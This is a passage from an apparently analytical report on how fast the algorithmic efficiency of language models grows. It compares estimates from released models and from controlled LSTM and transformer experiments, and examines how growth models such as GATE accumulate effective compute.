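The most recent figure, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. It comes from a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. It covers one small model and one measure, and the paper lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects other figures near the bottom of the range, including a guess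 of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold a year from falling prices.

| Source | Evidence | Growth in S per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023, joint model | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, joint model | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks, fixed score | 16× to 57× | 2 to 200 around a guess of 20 |
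| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement across studies | 10× | 2 to 50 |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026 | GPT-2's loss, fixed score | 2.5× | none |

These estimates are not fully independent. Ho is an author of three of them, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures. If those figures are too low for recent models, several of the estimates are too high for the same reason.

### Frontier and catch-up progress

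Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a model has already reached, and the fixed-score method measures it directly. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model has yet reached. Measuring it would require applying old methods at a much larger scale, an experiment that Hernandez and Brown imagined but did not run.

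Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can train on the leading model's output, know that the goal is achievable, and may learn how the leader reached it. Scher notes one reason to doubt this, which is that a modest improvement in algorithms could replace an enormous amount of compute at the frontier if extra compute brings rapidly diminishing returns there.

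The rate an economic model should use depends on what it has to predict. The date at which AI first becomes able to do a task depends on frontier progress. Catch-up progress affects how soon other developers can train a model to do the same task, and at what cost. A modeller who multiplies the compute of the largest training run by Scher's 16 or 57 is applying an estimate of catch-up progress to a frontier model.

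### Capability measures and unrecorded compute

Loss on a fixed text changes slowly and measures only how well a model predicts that text. Benchmarks cover tasks closer to paid work, but developers can prepare for them, and test questions can leak into training data. Either would make newer models look more efficient than they are in use. The Rosetta Stone scale also gives more weight to mathematics and reasoning, where recent progress has been fast. The difference between 2.7 and 6 times a year may reflect the choice of measure as well as faster progress in recent years.

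Compute records are incomplete as well. Developers pre-train a model on a large body of text, then post-train it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Most compute estimates mainly cover pre-training. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 10^25 for post-training that nobody outside the company can count, the estimate of S will be twice as high as it should be, because it includes the benefit of the uncounted compute.

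The 2024 study, by contrast, leaves out genuine improvements in post-training, which may be large. Ho's survey cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on two tests of science and mathematics. These models also use more computation per answer. A fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score may therefore partly reflect a shift of computation from training to inference, and a growth model that applies S to both would leave out the added inference compute.

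### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 equation also assumes that every developer has equally good software at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption can seriously distort the result, because developers decide how much compute and data to use after learning how good their algorithms are.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be biased if they assume that all models released in the same year used equally efficient algorithms. For example, one laboratory might have algorithms four times as efficient as another's, while the other uses four times as much compute to release an equally capable model that year. The extra compute would then appear to have had no effect, so the estimate would attribute too little of the progress over the years to compute and too much to algorithms. If the laboratory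 with better algorithms also used more compute, the estimate would attribute the effects of both advantages to compute and understate algorithmic progress.

Whitfill sees the 2024 study's low exponent on data as a sign that it overestimates progress. The exponent is 0.04 in that study but about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed. Because the rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 cuts the growth of effective data ninefold, from 0.90 to about 0.10 logarithmic units a year. If the logarithmic growth rate of the whole estimate fell by the same factor, S would grow by about 12% a year instead of 2.7-fold.

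Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Most of the models with known compute used between about 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which the competing exponents are hard to distinguish using their fit. Whitfill's simulations also show that the bias can be upward or downward. He set true growth at 45% a year and used the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. A correlation of −0.5 between dataset size and the quality of a laboratory's software raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. He cautions that these magnitudes depend on how widely software quality varies, which he had to assume.

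*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this problem by estimating k within LLaMA families, whose models share the same methods. The paper also estimates k from all models together, which gives a higher k of 0.22 and lower rates of progress, 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. According to the paper, this version probably understates progress, since developers with more compute usually trained later and with better algorithms. The LLaMA estimates have a different weakness, because they apply a k based on three families from one company to all developers.

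### Data, distillation and synthetic data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data account for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He says few recent changes to algorithms have had a large effect. The main exceptions he names are training on problems whose answers a program can check and a stage added between pre-training and post-training, both of which depend on suitable datasets. He considers improvements to optimisers and network design minor compared with better data.

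A comparison in Ho's survey makes the argument more plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain such a large gain. Their data differ much more, because developers have moved from largely unprocessed web pages to filtered text and synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, and the data supplier Surge AI has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

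Distillation can produce especially large apparent savings in training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of a larger model called BERT and needed 3% as much training compute. A researcher who counts only the small model's compute records a 33-fold gain in efficiency. If the researcher also counts BERT's training, the total is 3% more than training BERT alone took.

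*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment with a similar result. It tests publicly known training methods and open datasets from 2019 to 2025 at a relatively small scale. The methods range from those of GPT-2 to those of OLMo-2, a later open model. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages recommended by Reddit users, to far larger collections filtered by software that predicts which text will improve a model. Most of the gain came from the data, although the paper calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

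Other results fit this explanation less well. In 2025, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis and still found sixfold growth. Including those models lowered the estimate to about fivefold. If distillation explained most of the measured progress, excluding distilled models should have lowered the rate. The test is imperfect because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, and even leading models may be partly distilled. The 2024 study also found rapid progress in predicting general text, which should benefit less than benchmark scores from data aimed at particular tasks.

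That study also attributed nearly all progress to the use of data and very little to the use of parameters, which seems to support Millidge. But its equation cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data. Ho later added that small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split between data and parameters, while the total stayed more stable. He concludes that better data are an important part of the explanation but doubts they are all of it. Another possible explanation is that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs.

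*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats data as a separate input whose scarcity could limit capabilities. If S grew mainly because companies bought and generated better data, an economic model that attributes all of that growth to researchers overstates what additional research alone would achieve.

### Ten years of compounding

A growth model compounds the yearly rate of algorithmic progress. The table below does this for several of the rates over ten years and combines the results with a compute stock, Q, that grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip purchases.

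| Growth in S per year | Basis | S after ten years | Effective compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12× | 2024 estimate, slowed by Whitfill's factor of nine | 3 | 3 × 10^4 |
| 2× | Lower end of Ho's 2026 interval | 1,000 | 1 × 10^7 |
| 2.7× | 2024 estimate | 2 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^8 |
| 6× | 2025 benchmark estimate | 6 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^11 |
| 10× | Ho's 2026 best guess | 1 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^14 |
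| 50× | Upper end of Ho's 2026 interval | 1 × 10^17 | 9 × 10^20 |

Across Ho's interval, effective compute after ten years varies by about 14 powers of ten. Raising Q's growth from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year would make effective compute only 16 times larger. Uncertainty about software therefore far outweighs uncertainty about hardware in a ten-year projection.

Ho's interval mostly describes uncertainty about a single underlying rate. If a modeller instead draws a new rate from it for every simulated year, high and low draws partly cancel. The 80% range after ten years then spans about 4.4 powers of ten, which makes the forecast look much more certain than the evidence allows.

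High rates of progress also become hard to believe over a decade. Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At tenfold progress a year, matching it ten years later would take 5 × 10^16 FLOP, which is a tenth of what training AlexNet took in 2012 and less than a minute of computation on one H100 at peak speed. At Scher's 57-fold rate, it would take about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP, roughly what AlexNet used to classify a single image.

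## Controlled training experiments and the limits of a single multiplier

Released models differ in compute, data and design all at once, but researchers can separate these effects by training models themselves. In an ablation experiment, they replace one component of a modern design with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they train two designs at many sizes and check whether one design's compute saving over the other stays the same as the models grow.

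*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, uses both methods to try to explain the 22,000-fold rise in S that Ho and colleagues inferred from released language models. Gundlach and colleagues published the paper in November 2025 and have since revised several of its figures.

### Ablations on a small transformer

The ablations used a transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues swapped one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and recorded the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

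| Component | Newer version | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of values inside the network) | Before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Position encoding (how the network represents word order) | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| Activation function (what each unit does to its input) | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
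| Learning-rate schedule | Various | Under 1.05× |

The savings from individual components do not multiply when the components are combined. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the individual savings gave a predicted 3.55-fold saving for the modern version, but they measured only a 1.33-fold saving. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern network than among the parts it was designed for, so testing it there alone overstates the saving from its modern replacement.

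*Pretraining progress is mostly data* shows a similar shortfall. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the change in datasets from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the change in training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but the measured joint saving was only about 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year). Multiplying published savings to build S would therefore overstate it.

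### LSTMs and transformers

The comparison between transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before 2017, showed the larger effect. An LSTM processes tokens in order and carries forward a fixed-size summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs took roughly 1 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

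Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues put this irreducible loss at 1.9, subtracted it, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The figure of 29 is a modest extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the lower loss, several times more than the largest LSTM run used.

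The figure of 7.9 leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. Multiplying it by rough published estimates for better data, better tokenization, and one more design change gives only 76. That leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for, unless the savings are much larger in larger training runs.

### Why the slope matters

Let F be raw training compute. Suppose reducible loss is a × F^(−α) under the old method and b × F^(−β′) under the new one. (β′ is unrelated to the β in the law of research.) A run of F with the new method has the same loss as a run of X with the old method when

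a × X^(−α) = b × F^(−β′).

Solving for X gives X = (a/b)^(1/α) × F^(β′/α). Dividing by F gives the compute multiplier:

X/F = (a/b)^(1/α) × F^(β′/α − 1).

If the two slopes are equal, F cancels and the multiplier is the constant (a/b)^(1/α), which can serve as S. If the new method has the steeper slope, the multiplier rises with compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues recognised that progress might change the slope in this way, but they lacked data from models that differed enough in size to test it.

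Gundlach and colleagues found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 74.9 and β′ = 0.089 for the transformer with 2017 components. The multiplier is then about 7.7 × 10^(−5) × F^0.33, so it grows 2.1-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer training run (FLOP) | LSTM run with the same loss (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
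| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,290 |

The modern transformer's slope is 0.093, close to the older version's 0.089. The same formula gives an exponent of 0.045 for this comparison, so a tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by only 11%. Changing the optimiser also left the slope almost unchanged. On this evidence, C = Q × S fits changes within the transformer family fairly well, but not the replacement of LSTMs.

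A multiplier "at 10^22 FLOP" is also ambiguous when slopes differ. If the transformer uses 10^22 FLOP, the LSTM needs 1,290 times as much compute to match it, but if the LSTM uses 10^22 FLOP, the transformer can match it with about 220 times less.

### The reconstruction of progress to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the trend for notable models reached in 2023. They estimated a total saving of 3,360 times relative to an LSTM, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012. This saving is the product of three factors: 352 from switching from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from dividing compute better between parameters and data, and about 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the gain.

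The second of these innovations corrected a mistake in how developers enlarged their models. A widely used 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most additional compute into parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used a published equation for loss, without training any models, to calculate how much compute the new rule saves. They estimated almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and a factor of about 46 at 10^25. The saving grows with scale even though the network's design does not change. The calculation assumes that developers followed the old rule and then the new one, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

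The first version of the paper extrapolated to about 10^23 FLOP, where Epoch AI reported a total gain of over 20,000-fold. That seemed to account for the whole estimate by Ho and colleagues. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of that version, attributed less than 10% of the improvement to innovations whose savings do not depend on scale. The paper's current version leaves a factor of 6.5 of the estimate unexplained. By its formulas, ending the extrapolation at a lower compute level accounts for a factor of about four of the sixfold drop in the total, so the total depends heavily on where the extrapolation stops.

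The estimated total efficiency gain also depends on small differences in slope. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer slopes by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they did not. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in every case, so the experiments are better evidence of which innovations mattered than of how much compute they saved.

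### Tests at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that some innovations, which they called compute-dependent, save more compute in larger models, while compute-independent ones help about equally at every scale. They classed the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11. Their estimates for compute-independent changes were much smaller, at a factor of about 1.7 each for layer normalisation and rotary position encoding.

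They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, compared with about 600,000 for full training. The saving is the baseline's step count divided by the number of steps the altered model needed to reach the same loss. A value below one means the change increased the compute needed to reach that loss.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
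|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three of the above | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two changes, which simplify attention, worked better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. The supposedly compute-independent changes helped at both sizes, but their combined saving fell by almost half when model size roughly doubled. If that decline continued, they would contribute little to the largest models. But the decline may not continue, because the two sizes are close together and short runs can favour changes that speed up early training.

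The reported savings for multi-query and sparse attention are also inconsistent with their losses. At the larger size, both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline. By the definition Sanderson and colleagues used, that implies a saving of at least one, yet they report 0.93 and 0.96. Correcting this would strengthen the case that these two methods improve with size, but the inconsistency makes the exact figures unreliable.

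FlashAttention shows a different limit of the measure. It performs the same attention calculation with fewer slow transfers of data to and from memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but saved almost no training steps. A study that counts only FLOP would miss this gain, while an economic model that measures computing capacity by actual throughput would attribute it to hardware.

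### Growth in compute counted as growth in algorithms

Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers and then invent nothing more, while their training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. By the derivation above, the multiplier relative to an LSTM still grows by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6-fold a year. In a growth accounting exercise, an economist who measured S against LSTMs would therefore record 4.1-fold growth in compute and 1.6-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The product, 6.5-fold growth in effective compute, would be correct for those years, but all of it would come from the growth in compute.

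The error appears when the economist changes one factor without adjusting the other. If training compute only doubled each year, the product form would predict 3.2-fold annual growth in effective compute, when the true figure would be 2.5-fold. If training compute stopped growing, S would stop growing too, but a model with an independent S would still predict 1.6-fold growth a year, or a hundredfold gain over ten years.

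*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes another way to count the same gain twice. A company buys more chips, and the added communication between them cuts chip utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%. If the company calls their work a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, and an analyst multiplies that by the growth in chips at constant utilisation, the total includes the 1.5-fold gain twice.

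The multiplier depends on the size of a single training run, but growth models usually apply S to the whole compute stock, Q. If a country split the compute for one large run equally among a hundred smaller ones, the multiplier relative to an LSTM would fall by a factor of 4.5, even though Q stayed the same. This is why Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited large developers most. They estimate that the gain from algorithms may be only 20-fold for a run of 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

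A freeze in training compute would therefore slow both parts of effective compute, though it would probably not stop progress altogether. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version of the MIT figures to estimate how much algorithmic progress would slow. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With every training run held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so efficiency would have grown much more slowly under a freeze that began after its adoption.

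Limited compute can also delay discovery. Researchers who tested sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have concluded that it doubled the compute needed for training, and might have dropped it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme example of dependence on scale, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Once that compute stops growing, capability eventually stagnates, even if research continues.

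The history does not show what researchers would find under a compute freeze. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With fixed budgets they might search for other kinds of improvement, and nobody has measured how many of those exist. Sanderson and colleagues expect compute-independent gains to continue under hardware restrictions. The gains they tested are real but small, so their results are better evidence that progress would continue than that it would stay rapid.

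### The choice of reference method

When slopes differ, the choice of older method as the baseline can determine the measured rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same models show a constant twofold saving under the paper's assumptions, so the growth rate is zero.

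The unit of effective compute also depends on the reference method. A tenfold increase in compute for a transformer is equivalent to a 21-fold increase for an LSTM, so a gain of six orders of magnitude in LSTM-equivalent compute is only 4.5 orders of magnitude in transformer-equivalent compute. An assumption that some capability requires a million times today's effective compute is therefore ambiguous unless the modeller specifies the reference method.

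For some capabilities, the multiplier is infinite or undefined because the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, however much compute it is given. The last row of the LSTM table assumes that an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would stay on the curve fitted to runs of about 10^17 FLOP. The transformer in that comparison exists, but nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute. If the LSTM would level off first, the figure of 1,290 is meaningless.

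Statisticians face a similar choice of base year when they build price indices, and one remedy is to update the base regularly and link the results. To apply this here, a researcher would compare each year's best method with the previous year's at the scale developers currently use. The resulting index would show a large jump when the transformer arrived and small gains in later years. This approach would require new training runs at that scale every year, which is expensive, and it could not assign a finite value to an entirely new ability.

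### How far the experiments reach

The largest training runs by Gundlach and colleagues used less than a billionth of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. They fitted the LSTM slope over about one order of magnitude of compute, from 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP, and extrapolated it over another five. Epoch AI notes that the dependence on scale might itself vary with scale, in which case a straight-line extrapolation fails.

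Tuning is another weak point, because better settings for the larger LSTMs could narrow the gap with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues checked their transformer slope against earlier work with similar data, which found values from 0.092 to 0.106, but they found very little to compare their LSTM slope with. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until later experiments with different settings nearly closed the gap. An earlier study of speech provides some independent support for the result, since it also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

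The paper may understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale, because it assigns mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold saving in compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of these models over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and predicts more than a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. If nothing else changed, replacing two with seven would raise the total by a factor of about 3.5 and close much of the remaining gap with Ho and colleagues.

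Savings can also shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and finds that the best alternatives to AdamW cut compute by a factor of only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, less than in smaller models. Many larger savings in earlier studies came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned old one. Savings from filtering training data may also shrink, because small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model may gain more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. If so, the twelvefold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP is too high for frontier models.

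The MIT experiments leave out data because losses on different datasets are not comparable. They also leave out post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement in AI. Forethought thinks the benefits of post-training probably grow with scale, since a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for doing so, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its February 2026 survey without much growth in training compute. Better data explain that improvement more easily than old innovations that reduce compute needs more at larger scales.

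### Where one number still works

A constant S is a reasonable approximation when the methods have similar slopes, as the old and modern transformers did, or when the range of compute is short. Even for the LSTM comparison, where the slopes differ most, applying a multiplier measured at one scale to a run ten times larger gives an error of about a factor of two. That error is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates from released models.

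A single multiplier also works better when compute grows steadily. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, uses a single rate of algorithmic progress on the grounds that a steeper slope has the same effect as multiplying the growth rate of investment by a constant. This is consistent with the derivation above, since F^(β′/α) grows at a constant rate if F does. A forecaster who extends both trends unchanged will therefore get the right total, even after attributing part of it to the wrong cause. The approximation fails when compute growth speeds up, slows down or stops, and economists often want to study those scenarios.

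A modeller can allow for this by adding a parameter γ and replacing S with S × F^γ. Effective training compute then becomes S × F^(1+γ), and S measures only what new methods add at a fixed scale. In the MIT fits, γ is about 0.33 for the change from LSTMs to transformers and 0.045 for later changes in components. Nobody has published an estimate of γ for current methods, including post-training.

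## How growth models accumulate effective compute

Growth models make the rates of progress in chips and algorithms depend on how much the economy invests, whereas forecasts that extend past trends take those rates as given. In *GATE*, a social planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research, and software research. The planner also divides effective compute, C, between training AI systems and running them. This imaginary decision-maker knows the whole model and seeks the most valuable stream of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Using a planner means Epoch AI doesn't have to model competition among chip makers and AI developers.

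The simulation starts in early 2025 with yearly spending of $200 billion on compute, $100 billion on hardware research and $5 billion on software research. As AI takes over more tasks, output rises and the planner has more to invest in all three.

### Research spending

Hardware efficiency (H) and algorithmic efficiency (S) each follow Jones's law of research, with separate values for the constant θ and the exponents β and λ. Research effort R is measured in dollars a year. Epoch AI sets the two values of θ so that H initially grows at 27.5% a year and S at 70%. With continuous compounding, these are yearly factors of 1.3 and 2.0. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses 1.37 and 3 for the same quantities, and several of the estimates from released models are even higher.

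In a long simulation, the exponents matter more than the starting rates. λ is 0.14 for both hardware and software, so doubling either research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. β is 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software, so the return to research spending, λ/β, is 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. S would keep growing at 70% a year only if the software budget grew about fivefold a year, and the budget would then exceed world output in a little over six years. With a constant budget, S would reach about 39 times its starting level after ten years, compared with 1,100 times if growth stayed at 70%.

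The returns are this low because the model measures effort in dollars. Epoch AI started from a λ of 0.4 for researchers and multiplied it by 0.35, its estimate of how strongly research labour responds to extra money. It cites much higher returns to researchers' effort, 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead proposes measuring effort by the average growth in researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, weighted by each input's share of spending.

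A planner also invests more in research than companies would, because it counts the benefits to everyone. An optional setting corrects for this by making the planner treat only a fraction (one eighth by default) of its research budget as effective. If the planner replaces R with R/8 in the law, the gain it expects from an extra dollar falls by only a quarter, because λ is small.

### Depreciation and adjustment costs

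In *GATE*, 30% of the compute stock, Q, wears out each year. The evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Its chips lasted about 2.8 years on average, which implies a failure rate of 36% a year. However, replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) uses a similar rate of 31.5% for computers, taken from a 1997 study of depreciation.

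Epoch AI also justifies the high depreciation rate by obsolescence, which fits poorly with a stock measured in FLOP. A chip that has lost half its resale value still performs as many operations as before. Obsolescence reduces Q only when an owner switches old chips off, for instance because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. That decision depends on how fast chips improve, so a constant rate is a simplification. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), AI capital depreciates faster when the frontier advances faster, by an amount that depends on demand and market structure.

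Adding capacity quickly costs more than adding it slowly, because chip factories and their specialised equipment take years to build. Let G be the new capacity, in FLOP per year, that the economy adds in a year. Without frictions it would cost G/H dollars. In *GATE* it costs

Q/(χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × G/Q)^χ − 1].

By default, the timescale a is two years and the exponent χ is 4. The formula reduces to G/H for very small additions, but with these defaults the cost rises steeply for larger ones.

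| New capacity as a share of the stock | Net growth of the stock | Average cost, relative to 1/H | Cost of the last unit, relative to 1/H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3× | 4.1× |
| 60% | 30% | 4.7× | 11× |
| 100% | 70% | 10× | 27× |

In *GATE*, just replacing worn-out chips more than doubles their price. Costs rise much less for ordinary capital, where adding 100% to the stock in a year raises the average cost by half.

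Data from 2025 allow a rough test of the formula. According to Epoch AI's chip data, the stock was about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP per year at the start of the year and tripled during it, while buyers spent $196 billion on chips. With that starting stock, $200 billion of spending and the default H, the formula gives net growth of only 12%. Doubling H to allow for the better chips on sale that year raises this to 29%. The formula therefore looks far too steep, at least for that year. Suppliers may have borne some of the cost earlier, when they expanded their factories in anticipation of demand, which the formula does not account for.

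*GATE* still produces rapid growth at the start because it assumes a much smaller stock. Epoch AI began with outside estimates of 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP per year for the world's hardware, then reduced them to 10^28, reasoning that much of it was unavailable for AI. Spending $200 billion roughly doubles a stock that small in a year, despite the steep adjustment costs. The low stock and the high costs offset each other in the first year, so correcting only one of them will give strange results.

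### Ceilings

Physical limits bound how efficient chips can become, and Epoch AI expects algorithms to have limits too. The model multiplies the growth rate of S by

(ln S_max − ln S) / (ln S_max − ln S_0),

where S_max is the ceiling and S_0 the starting value. H has the same kind of term. The factor begins at one and falls to zero at the ceiling. If S_max is 10^4, research is half as productive once S reaches 100, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Under a constant research budget, the ceiling lowers S after ten years from 39 to about 24.

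Epoch AI calls the ceiling on S highly speculative, and its three arguments give widely different estimates. A theoretical minimum for the size of an image classifier suggests that software could improve by a factor of 10^10. A comparison between the computation in a human brain over 30 years and an earlier estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI suggests 10^12. The third argument is that language and vision software has improved by a factor of about 10^4 since 2014 and will more likely than not do so again. The default follows the third argument, and users can choose anything from 50 to 10^8. The choice has large effects if progress is fast. At Ho's guess of tenfold a year, S would reach 10^4 in four years if nothing slowed it down.

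The ceiling on H is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying an estimated limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary silicon chips by the energy a dollar would buy if electricity cost one cent per kilowatt-hour, then spreading the result over ten years. The efficiency limit is for 4-bit operations, while the starting value of H is for 16-bit ones. Using Epoch AI's 16-bit limit instead would lower the ceiling about sixteenfold.

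The heat that computation produces also limits how much of the stock is usable. Usable compute is Q/(1 + Q/C_L), where C_L is 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year, the most that highly efficient chips could do while producing 1% as much heat as the Earth gives off. When Q equals C_L, half of it is usable. If the actual stock at the start of 2025 grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach C_L in about 23 years, so this limit has almost no effect on the first two decades of a simulation.

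### The law of motion

Well below the heat limit, effective compute is C = Q × S. The stock changes by G − δ × Q a year, where δ is the depreciation rate. By the product rule, with g_S for the growth rate of S,

change in C = C × g_S − δ × C + G × S.

Better algorithms raise the effective compute of all installed capacity, wear and tear removes part of that capacity, and new capacity is added at the current level of algorithmic efficiency. H affects only the last term, by changing how much new capacity a given budget buys.

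Economists call progress disembodied if it makes existing equipment more productive, and embodied if people must buy new equipment to benefit from it. In *GATE*, software progress is entirely disembodied and hardware progress is entirely embodied. Suppose an economy starts the year with 100 units of effective compute, loses 30 to depreciation and buys 60, which leaves 130. A 40% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the whole stock from 130 to 182. If hardware efficiency rises by 40% instead, the same money buys 84 units, and the total is 70 + 84 = 154.

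That example leaves out adjustment costs, which widen the gap. The formula adds a cost when FLOP grow, even if the number of chips stays the same. If factories produce the same number of chips but each chip is 40% faster, *GATE* treats this as a rapid expansion and raises the cost by 61%. On the same budget, the economy could then afford only 69 units, for a total of 139. A factory that switches to a better design does face some costs, but there is little reason to expect them to match the cost of building more factories.

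How long the embodied gain takes to spread depends on turnover. If an economy has 100 units and buys 30 a year to replace losses, a permanent 40% improvement in hardware raises the effective stock to 112 after one year, 126 after three and eventually 140, while the same improvement in software raises it to 140 at once. The difference is small when the stock is growing fast, because most of it is new. If the stock would triple from 100 to 300 in a year without either improvement, the software gain raises it to 420 and the hardware gain to 392.

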